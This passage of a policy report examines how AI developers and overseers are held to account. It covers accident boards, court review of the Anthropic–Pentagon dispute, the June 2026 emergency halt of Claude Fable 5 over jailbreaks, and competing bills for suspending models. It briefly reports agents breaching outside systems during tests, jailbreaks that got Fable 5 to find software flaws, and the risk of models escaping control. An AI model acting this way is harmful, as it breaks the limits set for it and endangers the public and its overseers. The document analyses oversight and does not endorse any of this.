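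The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, but does not regulate airlines. Congress created it inside the Department of Transportation in 1967. In 1974, the year Congress voted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, it also made the board fully independent, because investigators would sometimes have to criticise the department's own agencies.

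The board can demand evidence. It publishes its view of the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot write safety rules for the industry or fine companies for unsafe conduct. The transportation secretary must answer each recommendation addressed to the department in writing within 90 days, which gives the board some influence without letting it issue orders. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear its conclusions.

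After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the independent US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to an emergency. The Federal Aviation Administration had accepted those assumptions when it approved the aircraft, so it would have had a motive to play down their flaws if it had run the inquiry alone.

AI already produces incidents that such a board could study. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 AI companies disclosed new cases of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests. House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies, but legislators face electoral pressure and have few technical staff. Schwab and colleagues found no body in the 20 jurisdictions they studied that was responsible for combining incident reports from different developers, so the same fault could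 appear in several companies' models without anyone noticing. Testers may need investigating too. The 19 cases the British institute disclosed happened during its own tests, and an outside investigator could examine whether its precautions were adequate.

The aviation approach would need some changes for AI. A crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders, but the evidence of an AI incident is mostly on a company's servers, and engineers may delete records or retrain the model before anyone asks for them. Investigators would need the power to order the company to preserve its records and the version of the model involved. They would also need a clear rule for choosing cases, since AI models misbehave far more often than airliners crash.

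The US Department of Homeland Security set up a similar body for cyberattacks in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry. In 2024 the board found that avoidable security failures at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and it existed only by executive action. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

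Lawmakers from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board in November 2026 after a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board created by statute would be harder to abolish than its predecessor, but its members could still lose their posts, as the transport board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, did when Trump dismissed him in May 2025.

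## What courts can check, and how closely

Federal judges serve for life unless Congress removes them by impeachment, so a president cannot dismiss them the way a president can dismiss regulators and accident investigators. Judges can therefore still cancel an overseer's decision after *Slaughter*. In judicial review, they examine whether the decision was lawful, fairly made and supported by reasons, not whether they would have made the same decision. On many questions they show deference, meaning that they give weight to the agency's own view of the facts or the law, and the amount of deference often decides the case.

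### The grounds, and how hard judges look

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action if the agency exceeded its legal authority, skipped a required procedure, lacked adequate reasons or violated a constitutional right.

Courts review an agency's legal authority most closely. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now determine the best reading themselves. Congress can still give an agency discretion over some choices, and courts then decide the limits of that discretion.

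Courts judge an agency's reasons by the standard set in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because most manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court held that the decision was arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency also fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or if its explanation contradicts its own evidence or is too implausible to attribute to expertise.

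Earlier the same month, the Court had reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission much less strictly. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), it let the commission assume, when licensing reactors, that buried nuclear waste would release nothing significant into the environment. The commission had admitted that this was uncertain and explained why it assumed it anyway. The justices said courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

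Courts almost never review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked an agency to act against the drugs used in lethal injections, and the Supreme Court held that judges should normally leave such refusals alone.

| What the judge examines | Usual scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Meaning of a statute | Judge decides afresh |
| Required procedure | Strict, unless the mistake clearly made no difference |
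| Reasons for a decision | Judge checks the reasoning but does not choose the policy |
| Scientific prediction | Very deferential |
| Refusal to enforce | Usually none |

Suppose a statute let an agency block any AI model that gives "substantial help" with a biological weapon. A judge would decide what the phrase covers, but would probably accept the agency's estimate of how much help a particular model gives. Officials therefore have a reason to present a contestable decision as a prediction. Congress can change how closely courts review these decisions, and some AI bills would set their own standard of review for orders that block a model.

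### When must the hearing come first?

Due process is the right to notice, reasons and a chance to answer before, or soon after, the state takes something away. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) tells American judges how much of it a person should get. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after a written exchange but before any hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

1. the importance of what the person stands to lose;
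2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far a better one would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of a better procedure.

Eldridge lost because disability benefit cases like his depended mostly on medical records, he had been able to reply in writing, and he could get a full hearing later.

Judges rarely put numbers on these factors, but an invented example shows how they interact. Suppose a wrongful halt would cost an AI developer $200 million, and two days of written argument would cut the chance of a mistaken order from 20% to 10%. Hearing the argument first would save $20 million on average. If those two days carry a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, waiting costs $100 million on average, and officials should act first and listen afterwards. If the chance is one in 10,000, waiting costs $10 million, and they should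 hear the developer first. Whether to wait therefore depends on the probability of disaster, which the agency itself usually estimates.

### Anthropic v. Department of War

The fullest test of these rules on an AI company began as a contract dispute, with the government acting as a customer rather than a regulator. The legal standards would be much the same for an AI agency, however. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the evidence in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026).

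In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he might label it a supply-chain risk, or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply the models.

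Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter arrived on 4 March and invoked section 3252, a 2010 law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them.

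The government gave its entire rationale in a four-page memorandum written after the two announcements. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum, although the department's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has it, and that the department tests each new version before use. The government did not dispute this. Michael repeated his warning in a court declaration on 17 March but dropped it from the next one, a week later.

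The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future version of Claude. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only the department's loss of trust distinguished Anthropic from other developers. The memorandum attributed that loss of trust partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms but kept quiet. But similar restrictions had applied for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a security clearance and praised its work. No document mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

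Lin applied *Mathews* to the due process claim and accepted that both sides had weighty interests. But the government had shown no urgency, so it should have warned Anthropic, disclosed its unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing. Anthropic could then have corrected the mistake about remote control before the department acted on it.

Lin also held that the designation was arbitrary. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that a deal was "very close". The statute requires an explanation of why milder measures would fail, and Hegseth had not given one. Lin also read the statute as covering covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. The government conceded that the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic had no statutory basis, and did not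 defend it.

Anthropic lost one significant claim, that the president had exceeded his powers and so violated the separation of powers. The company had cited procurement statutes only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Lin could still stop agencies from carrying out the order, because it was retaliatory and the company had received no due process. She acknowledged that courts owe the government deference on national security, and left the department free to choose another AI supplier.

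### The parallel case in Washington

The department had also designated Anthropic under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Challenges under that law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*), so the company had to litigate in two courts at once.

On 8 April, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend this second designation while they considered the case (*Order*, 2026). They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought it would be mainly financial and "relatively contained". They weighed that harm against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict". They did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but agreed to hear the case quickly.

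The panel upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the department's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026).

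On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal against Lin's earlier, temporary injunction had been on hold until the Washington panel ruled. For now, Anthropic has won against one designation but remains subject to the other.

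The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Section 3252 refers to sabotage by "an adversary", while section 4713 refers to "any person" and has a faster procedure for urgent cases. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower class of threats.

The judges also disagreed about how far a technology's unpredictability can justify government action. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested at the hearing that Claude's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its maker were enough to justify the label. They have a point, since a military that waits for proof of sabotage may act too late. But every frontier model is unpredictable, so an official who needs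 only that and a loss of trust can exclude almost any AI company that argues with the government. Lin's approach requires a reason specific to the company, which leaves room for expert judgement and still gives a court something to check.

### What a lawsuit can and cannot do

Anthropic's lawsuit forced the government to produce its evidence, and a central claim failed within weeks. No congressional committee had accomplished this, although Hegseth had sent identical notices to six of them.

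Slowness is one weakness of court review. Lin issued a temporary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court, but her final ruling took about five and a half months and the Washington panel took about six and a half. By then a developer may have replaced the model in dispute. A company that wins may also gain little. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the department had wrongly labelled the technology company Hesai a "Chinese military company" without proper notice, but left the label in place while the department reconsidered.

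Courts handle secret evidence badly. The government filed its whole record against Anthropic in public. If Michael's memorandum had been classified, a judge might have read it without Anthropic's lawyers present, and nobody in the room would have known that the claim about remote control was wrong. In Britain, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates can challenge secret evidence on a party's behalf, but after seeing it they generally cannot discuss the case with that party without permission, so they would struggle to spot an engineering mistake that only the developer's staff would recognise.

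Going to court is also expensive. Two simultaneous lawsuits were worth paying for because Anthropic stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue, and it could call on its own senior scientists as witnesses. A start-up with one government customer would probably have accepted the department's terms.

### Who sues when a regulator clears a dangerous model?

A developer can challenge an order that blocks its model, but people put at risk by a wrongly approved model may be unable to challenge the approval in court. American plaintiffs need standing, which means a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed looser rules for an abortion drug lacked standing, because they neither prescribed nor used it. A citizen worried about an AI disaster would face a similar objection.

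Risk sometimes counts as injury. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge exemptions for a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, after experts estimated that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop skin cancer as a result. A large membership group could make the same argument against an AI regulator, but it would need to show a credible probability of harm, and the best estimate might be in the regulator's confidential files. Competitors have standing more often, though they may care more about delaying a rival than about safety.

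The threat of litigation therefore pushes a regulator towards leniency, which works against the excessive caution that critics see in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That commission lets people who live near a proposed reactor, usually within 50 miles, seek a hearing on its licence. Living nearby can't be the test for a model on the internet, but Congress could instead require written reasons for each clearance and let state attorneys general, or a public advocate with access to the test results, demand a hearing inside the agency. This is possible because the constitutional rule on standing applies to courts, not to agency hearings.

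### Review in the EU courts

If the European Commission orders a model off the market under the AI Act, the developer has two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The grounds for a challenge, which resemble the American ones, are lack of competence, breach of an essential procedure, breach of EU law and misuse of powers. Misuse of powers covers using a power for a purpose other than the one the law intended, much as Lin found Hegseth had done.

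EU judges can be demanding when they review the Commission's complex assessments, even though their test, whether it made a "manifest error", sounds very deferential. In 1991 the Court of Justice struck down a customs decision about a scientific microscope because the experts advising the Commission lacked the relevant scientific knowledge. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Commission lost a case over its decision to block a merger between packaging companies, which it had based on predictions of how they would behave afterwards. The Court held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion.

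Courts have been more lenient on health. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the official scientific committee had found no immediate risk. It held that the EU's institutions could depart from the committee's advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific weight and the risk was more than hypothetical. Courts would probably treat a safety order against an AI model similarly. Fines under the AI Act get the closest review, because the Court can cancel, reduce or increase them itself.

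Outsiders find it harder to sue in EU courts than in American ones. They must usually show that a decision affects them individually, and in 2021 the Court of Justice turned away families challenging EU climate laws, partly because climate change affects everybody. A lawsuit over an AI catastrophe would face the same difficulty. However, any member state or the European Parliament can sue without proving an injury, so a government that thought the Commission had cleared a dangerous model could bring a case.

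EU review can also take more than a decade. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the Court of Justice did not confirm the cancellation of that fine until 2024.

### Would specialist judges do better?

American judges have disagreed for decades about how closely to review agencies' technical decisions. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), on lead in petrol, Judge David Bazelon thought judges without scientific training should concentrate on whether the agency's procedure brought out the arguments. His colleague Harold Leventhal replied that judges must learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency had reasoned properly. A judge following Bazelon's approach would have caught the missing notice to Anthropic, but only one following Leventhal's would have caught an error about how a deployed model works, if the government had defended it.

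A specialist AI court would find it easier to follow Leventhal's advice, but companies and presidents would care intensely about who sat on it. Congress created a Commerce Court in 1910 to review railway regulation. Its judges often sided with the railways, the Senate removed one of them for corrupt dealings with litigants, and Congress abolished the court in 1913. This one failure does not rule out specialist courts. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal seats economists and other specialists beside lawyers and spreads the work over a larger pool of members. But an AI court would hear few cases, so each appointment would matter more.

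Court-appointed advisers carry less risk. In 1996 a federal judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four independent scientists, who reported two years later that the evidence did not link implants to the diseases they examined. A dispute over an AI model could not wait that long, so a court would need a list of vetted advisers before any case arrived. The advisers would also need to have no ties to the developers or the agency, which is hard in such a small field.

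In the Anthropic cases, an adviser could have explained whether the department's tests would detect a deliberately corrupted update. That might have helped the Washington judges assess how serious the "black box" worry was. It would not have helped them decide whether "any person" includes a company that openly refuses a contract, or how much distrust the law allows a secretary to act on. A court should put its advisers' advice in writing and let both sides answer it, so that the advisers don't become unaccountable judges.

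## Emergency orders to stop a model

An emergency order restricts a model at once, before the ordinary procedure is complete. Overseers want this power because a released model can reach millions of people within hours, while a judge may need weeks, and an order that waits for a full hearing may come too late. But officials can more easily make a mistake, or target a company they dislike, when nobody outside the agency has examined the order. In June 2026 the US government used such an order to stop two of Anthropic's models, under a law that Congress wrote to control exports.

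### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which the company reserved for selected users, but more safeguards. Testers soon found jailbreaks, or ways around these safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) describes one that the UK's AI Security Institute built within a few hours, and another from Amazon that reportedly alarmed the Commerce Department. Amazon's chief executive had phoned the Treasury secretary about it. According to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and Amodei declined.

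At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The restriction applied "until further notice" and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

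According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had offered only spoken evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model on this standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

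Both accounts could be true. A jailbreak can work and still give attackers little that they could not get from another model, and stopping one company's product would then prevent little harm. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned Lutnick about this in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), dated 18 June. They asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability and whether the department had tested all the models against one standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access.

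Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

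The remaining controls ended on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and would work with other companies on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. These may be sensible precautions, but Anthropic negotiated them while its best products were offline, and no court had decided whether the government was entitled to take those products offline.

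### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly often to makers of computer chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. It does not publish them. Secrecy makes some sense when the aim is to keep a foreign buyer from finding another route, but much less for a product with hundreds of millions of users, who could see that the model had gone without knowing why. The public learned the letter's wording only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

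The order's legal basis looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered foreigners of every nationality. He also relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

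Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 send questions and receive answers, and never see the model's weights or source code. The department itself explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. Its best reply is that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a method called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions whether this is enough, because the same rules do not treat giving a foreign national a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from the program.

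This weak point also made the order so sweeping. If Lutnick had restricted only users abroad, Anthropic could have blocked foreign connections and kept serving people in the United States.

A developer would still struggle to get an ordinary court review. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions that let judges set aside arbitrary decisions. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged export restrictions that the department had imposed over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit confirmed that companies can still argue that the department exceeded its powers, but only if the error is extreme. They can also still bring constitutional claims. Anthropic could therefore have alleged retaliation or a lack of due process, as it did against the Pentagon, but it could not have asked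 a judge simply to check whether Lutnick's evidence supported his order. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, one of the four who wrote to Lutnick, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives the following month. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. The procedure has five stages:

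1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary may skip this stage but must explain why in writing.
2. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately and lasts at most 45 days. It must state its basis, what would end it and any fix that would remove the danger.
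3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing within the department, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.
4. The Secretary may then issue a final order, which requires a written finding of fact and lasts 90 days.
5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but each renewal needs a fresh finding based on the facts at that time.

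The developer can apply at any point to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Congress receives a copy of each order within three days and a report twice a year on how the power has been used. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but need not publish provisional ones. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so deliberately can go to prison for up to 10 years.

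These rules are a great improvement on a secret letter with no end date. Their weak point is the first 45 days, because no court may review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. A Secretary who never issues a final order could therefore keep a model offline for up to 45 days without having to defend the evidence before a judge. Once there is a final order, the federal district court in Washington has sole jurisdiction. It must set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit and can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. In its summary of the bill, Rep. Trahan's office mentions the court's role but not the delay before a court can review an order.

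The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It does not mention the claim on which Anthropic won before Judge Lin, that officials had used a lawful-looking power to punish a company's speech. The Supreme Court is reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might hear such a case anyway, but the developer would first have to spend time arguing about whether the judge could hear it.

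The Secretary could not use the power against the same model twice on the same facts, which would prevent a string of 45-day halts. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8, and a developer could sue at once over any other order made on that ground. This restriction seems aimed at the June directive but might not have stopped it. Lutnick cited rules on military intelligence, not catastrophic risk, and gave no further reasons. A future Secretary could do the same, and a judge would then have to determine the real reason.

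### Anthropic's draft, which starts with a judge

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a single federal court in Washington to suspend a model. The court could suspend it for an initial 45 days. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, with several time limits still blank or in brackets.

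According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm to the public if the model stays available.

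Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the leaked draft, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage match the FRONTIER Act's, so the bills differ mainly in who must be convinced before the model goes offline.

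Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called the power to halt a model substantial and said it needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wanted a court to act quickly, as it can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers.

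American safety law has precedents both for requiring a court order and for letting inspectors act first. Under a 1970 statute, federal workplace inspectors who find an imminent danger must ask a court to stop it. The judge can issue an order before hearing from the employer, but that order lasts no more than five days. Mine inspectors can order everyone out of a dangerous mine on the spot, and the owner can challenge the order afterwards before an independent commission.

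Mowshowitz thinks a frontier model belongs in the second group, though he doesn't use the example of mines. He argues that a factory accident is an ordinary danger but a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down before arguing the case. He also notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The burden of proof is therefore heavier than it looks, because the department would have to build its case largely from evidence that the developer's own contractor had collected.

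Cimino promised to revise the draft's preemption clause, which overrides certain state laws, and conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. He proposed no specific change to the court's standard of review and said only that discussion would continue.

The draft may also do little about the abuse it is meant to prevent. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls. If he is right, a vindictive Secretary could send another letter like Lutnick's and avoid the judge whom an honest Secretary would have to persuade.

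### Amodei's outline

Amodei called for a slowdown in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Cimino said in October that Anthropic was still working out whether and how the essay's ideas could become law. Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November 2026, outlining legislation that goes beyond the leaked draft. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the leading companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

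A fixed wait before a company puts a new model to its riskiest use would reduce the need for emergency orders. If testers had the model for two months before that use, they could report a flaw, the company could reply and a judge could rule while the model was doing comparatively little. The wait would not help with a flaw found after release, as happened with Fable 5. A court would also find it hard to decide whether to block training, because the judge would have to assess a model that does not yet exist.

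### One suspected flaw under three procedures

To compare the procedures, suppose a company has released a model called Heron, and a tester reports that a certain prompt makes it write software for attacking water-treatment plants. Attackers cannot get such software elsewhere. On day 0, the commerce secretary decides that Heron must go offline and is ready to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary skips the advance notice, and the developer immediately requests a hearing. Under Anthropic's draft, assume the judge takes 17 days to rule, as Judge Lin did with her temporary injunction.

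| | Export-control letter | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary | Secretary | Federal judge |
| Heron goes offline | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 17 |
| Who bears the burden | Developer, who must apply for a licence | Secretary, at a hearing inside the department | Commerce Department, in court |
| Deadline for a ruling on the evidence | None | Day 30 | Judge rules before any halt |
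| First order expires | No set date | Day 45 at the latest | Day 62 |
| If the Secretary acts in bad faith | Halt continues unless a court finds a constitutional violation or an extreme error | Up to 45 days offline before ordinary court review | Secretary must mislead a judge, or use export controls instead |

Suppose taking Heron offline costs the company and its customers $10 million a day. If the tester is right, each day Heron stays online carries a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, which is an average loss of $100 million a day.

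If the flaw is real, waiting 17 days for the judge costs $1.7 billion on average, while keeping Heron offline for those days would have cost $170 million, so the FRONTIER Act saves about $1.5 billion. If the tester is wrong, the judge refuses the order and the company loses only its legal costs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has 30 days from the developer's request to hold the hearing and decide, and the order could run for another seven, so the mistake could cost up to $370 million. An export-control letter that lasted as long as the June directive would cost $180 million, but the letter would not require the Secretary to lift the restriction by then.

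On these figures, the FRONTIER Act is better than Anthropic's draft if at least one alarm in five is genuine. If the judge could rule in two days, the draft would be better unless about two-thirds or more of alarms were genuine. So a tight deadline for the judge could matter more than whether the judge defers to the department. These calculations leave out mistakes by the judge, which are more likely in two days than in 17.

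Anthropic and its critics disagree partly because they expect different rates of false alarms. People who trust the Secretary expect most alarms to be genuine and want the model offline first. A company that the Pentagon has unlawfully punished has reason to expect more false ones. A Secretary acting in bad faith could also do damage without issuing an order. Just mentioning the power to take a model offline for 45 days, with no ordinary court review, may be enough to win concessions from a company, and Congress would receive no report of the conversation.

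Congress could combine the two bills. The Secretary would stop Heron on day 0, but the order would lapse after five days unless a judge extended it. A false alarm would cost $50 million instead of $370 million, and a dangerous model would go offline as soon as it would under the FRONTIER Act. The judge could require only serious evidence of danger for the first extension, and full proof before approving a longer halt. Mowshowitz favours a similar arrangement, in which the government has a formal power to act first and the developer can quickly challenge its decision in court. The five-day limit would also have to cover export-control letters that effectively take a model offline. Otherwise, a Secretary with a weak case would send a letter to avoid the limit.

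## Fixed terms, sunset clauses and compulsory reviews

A 45-day emergency order ends unless the commerce secretary justifies a new one. Legislators can put similar limits on the officials who issue such orders and on the laws behind them. A fixed term ends one person's time in office. A sunset clause ends a law, power or body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review duty requires somebody to examine the law and report on it. If nobody acts by the date, the official's seat usually falls vacant and a power with a sunset clause ends, but a law with a review duty stays in force even without the report.

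### How many seats a president can fill

Members of a commission with staggered terms leave at different times, so a new president cannot replace them all at once. If the commission has *n* seats and each term lasts *T* years, an average of *n*/*T* terms end each year. A president who serves four years therefore fills an average of 4*n*/*T* seats if nobody leaves early.

| Body | Seats | Term | Seats filled in four years | Longest wait to appoint a majority |
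|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 years | 2 | 8 years |
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 years | about 3 | 4.2 years |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 5 | 5 years | 4 | 3 years |

In practice, members often leave early. Federal Reserve governors seldom stay for 14 years, and President Obama appointed seven new ones in eight years, rather than the four the formula predicts. Terms can also overrun. For example, a member of the Federal Trade Commission stays until a successor takes over.

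Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the figures for the two commissions are probably minimums, because a president can dismiss members without waiting for their terms to end. The Federal Reserve's governors kept their protection from at-will dismissal, so their long terms still limit how quickly a president can replace them.

Without removal protection, a fixed term only sets the longest an official can serve. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, and in 1976 Congress limited later directors to a single ten-year term, which keeps them from becoming too entrenched to remove. The president can still dismiss a director early, as President Trump did in 2017, less than four years into James Comey's term.

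### One long term and no second

Officials who hope for another term have a reason to please whoever decides on it, even if nobody can dismiss them. The legal scholar Joanna Shepherd found signs of this among American state supreme court judges in the 1990s, whose votes tended to match the politics of the people who would decide whether they kept their jobs. The pattern disappeared among judges in their last term before compulsory retirement.

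In 1970 Germany barred judges of its Federal Constitutional Court from serving a second term, so that they would have no reason to rule with reappointment in mind. Each of the 16 judges serves for 12 years, or until the age of 68 if that comes sooner. In December 2024 German legislators wrote the single term into the constitution, so a simple majority can no longer change it. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board are also limited to one term, which lasts eight years.

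A regulator loses some expertise when its commissioners can serve only one term. If five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms and none is reappointed, they average about three and a half years in the job. This loss matters less in AI than in most fields, because much of what an official learned about models seven years ago is out of date. Knowing how to run an investigation or read a company's safety plan stays useful, though.

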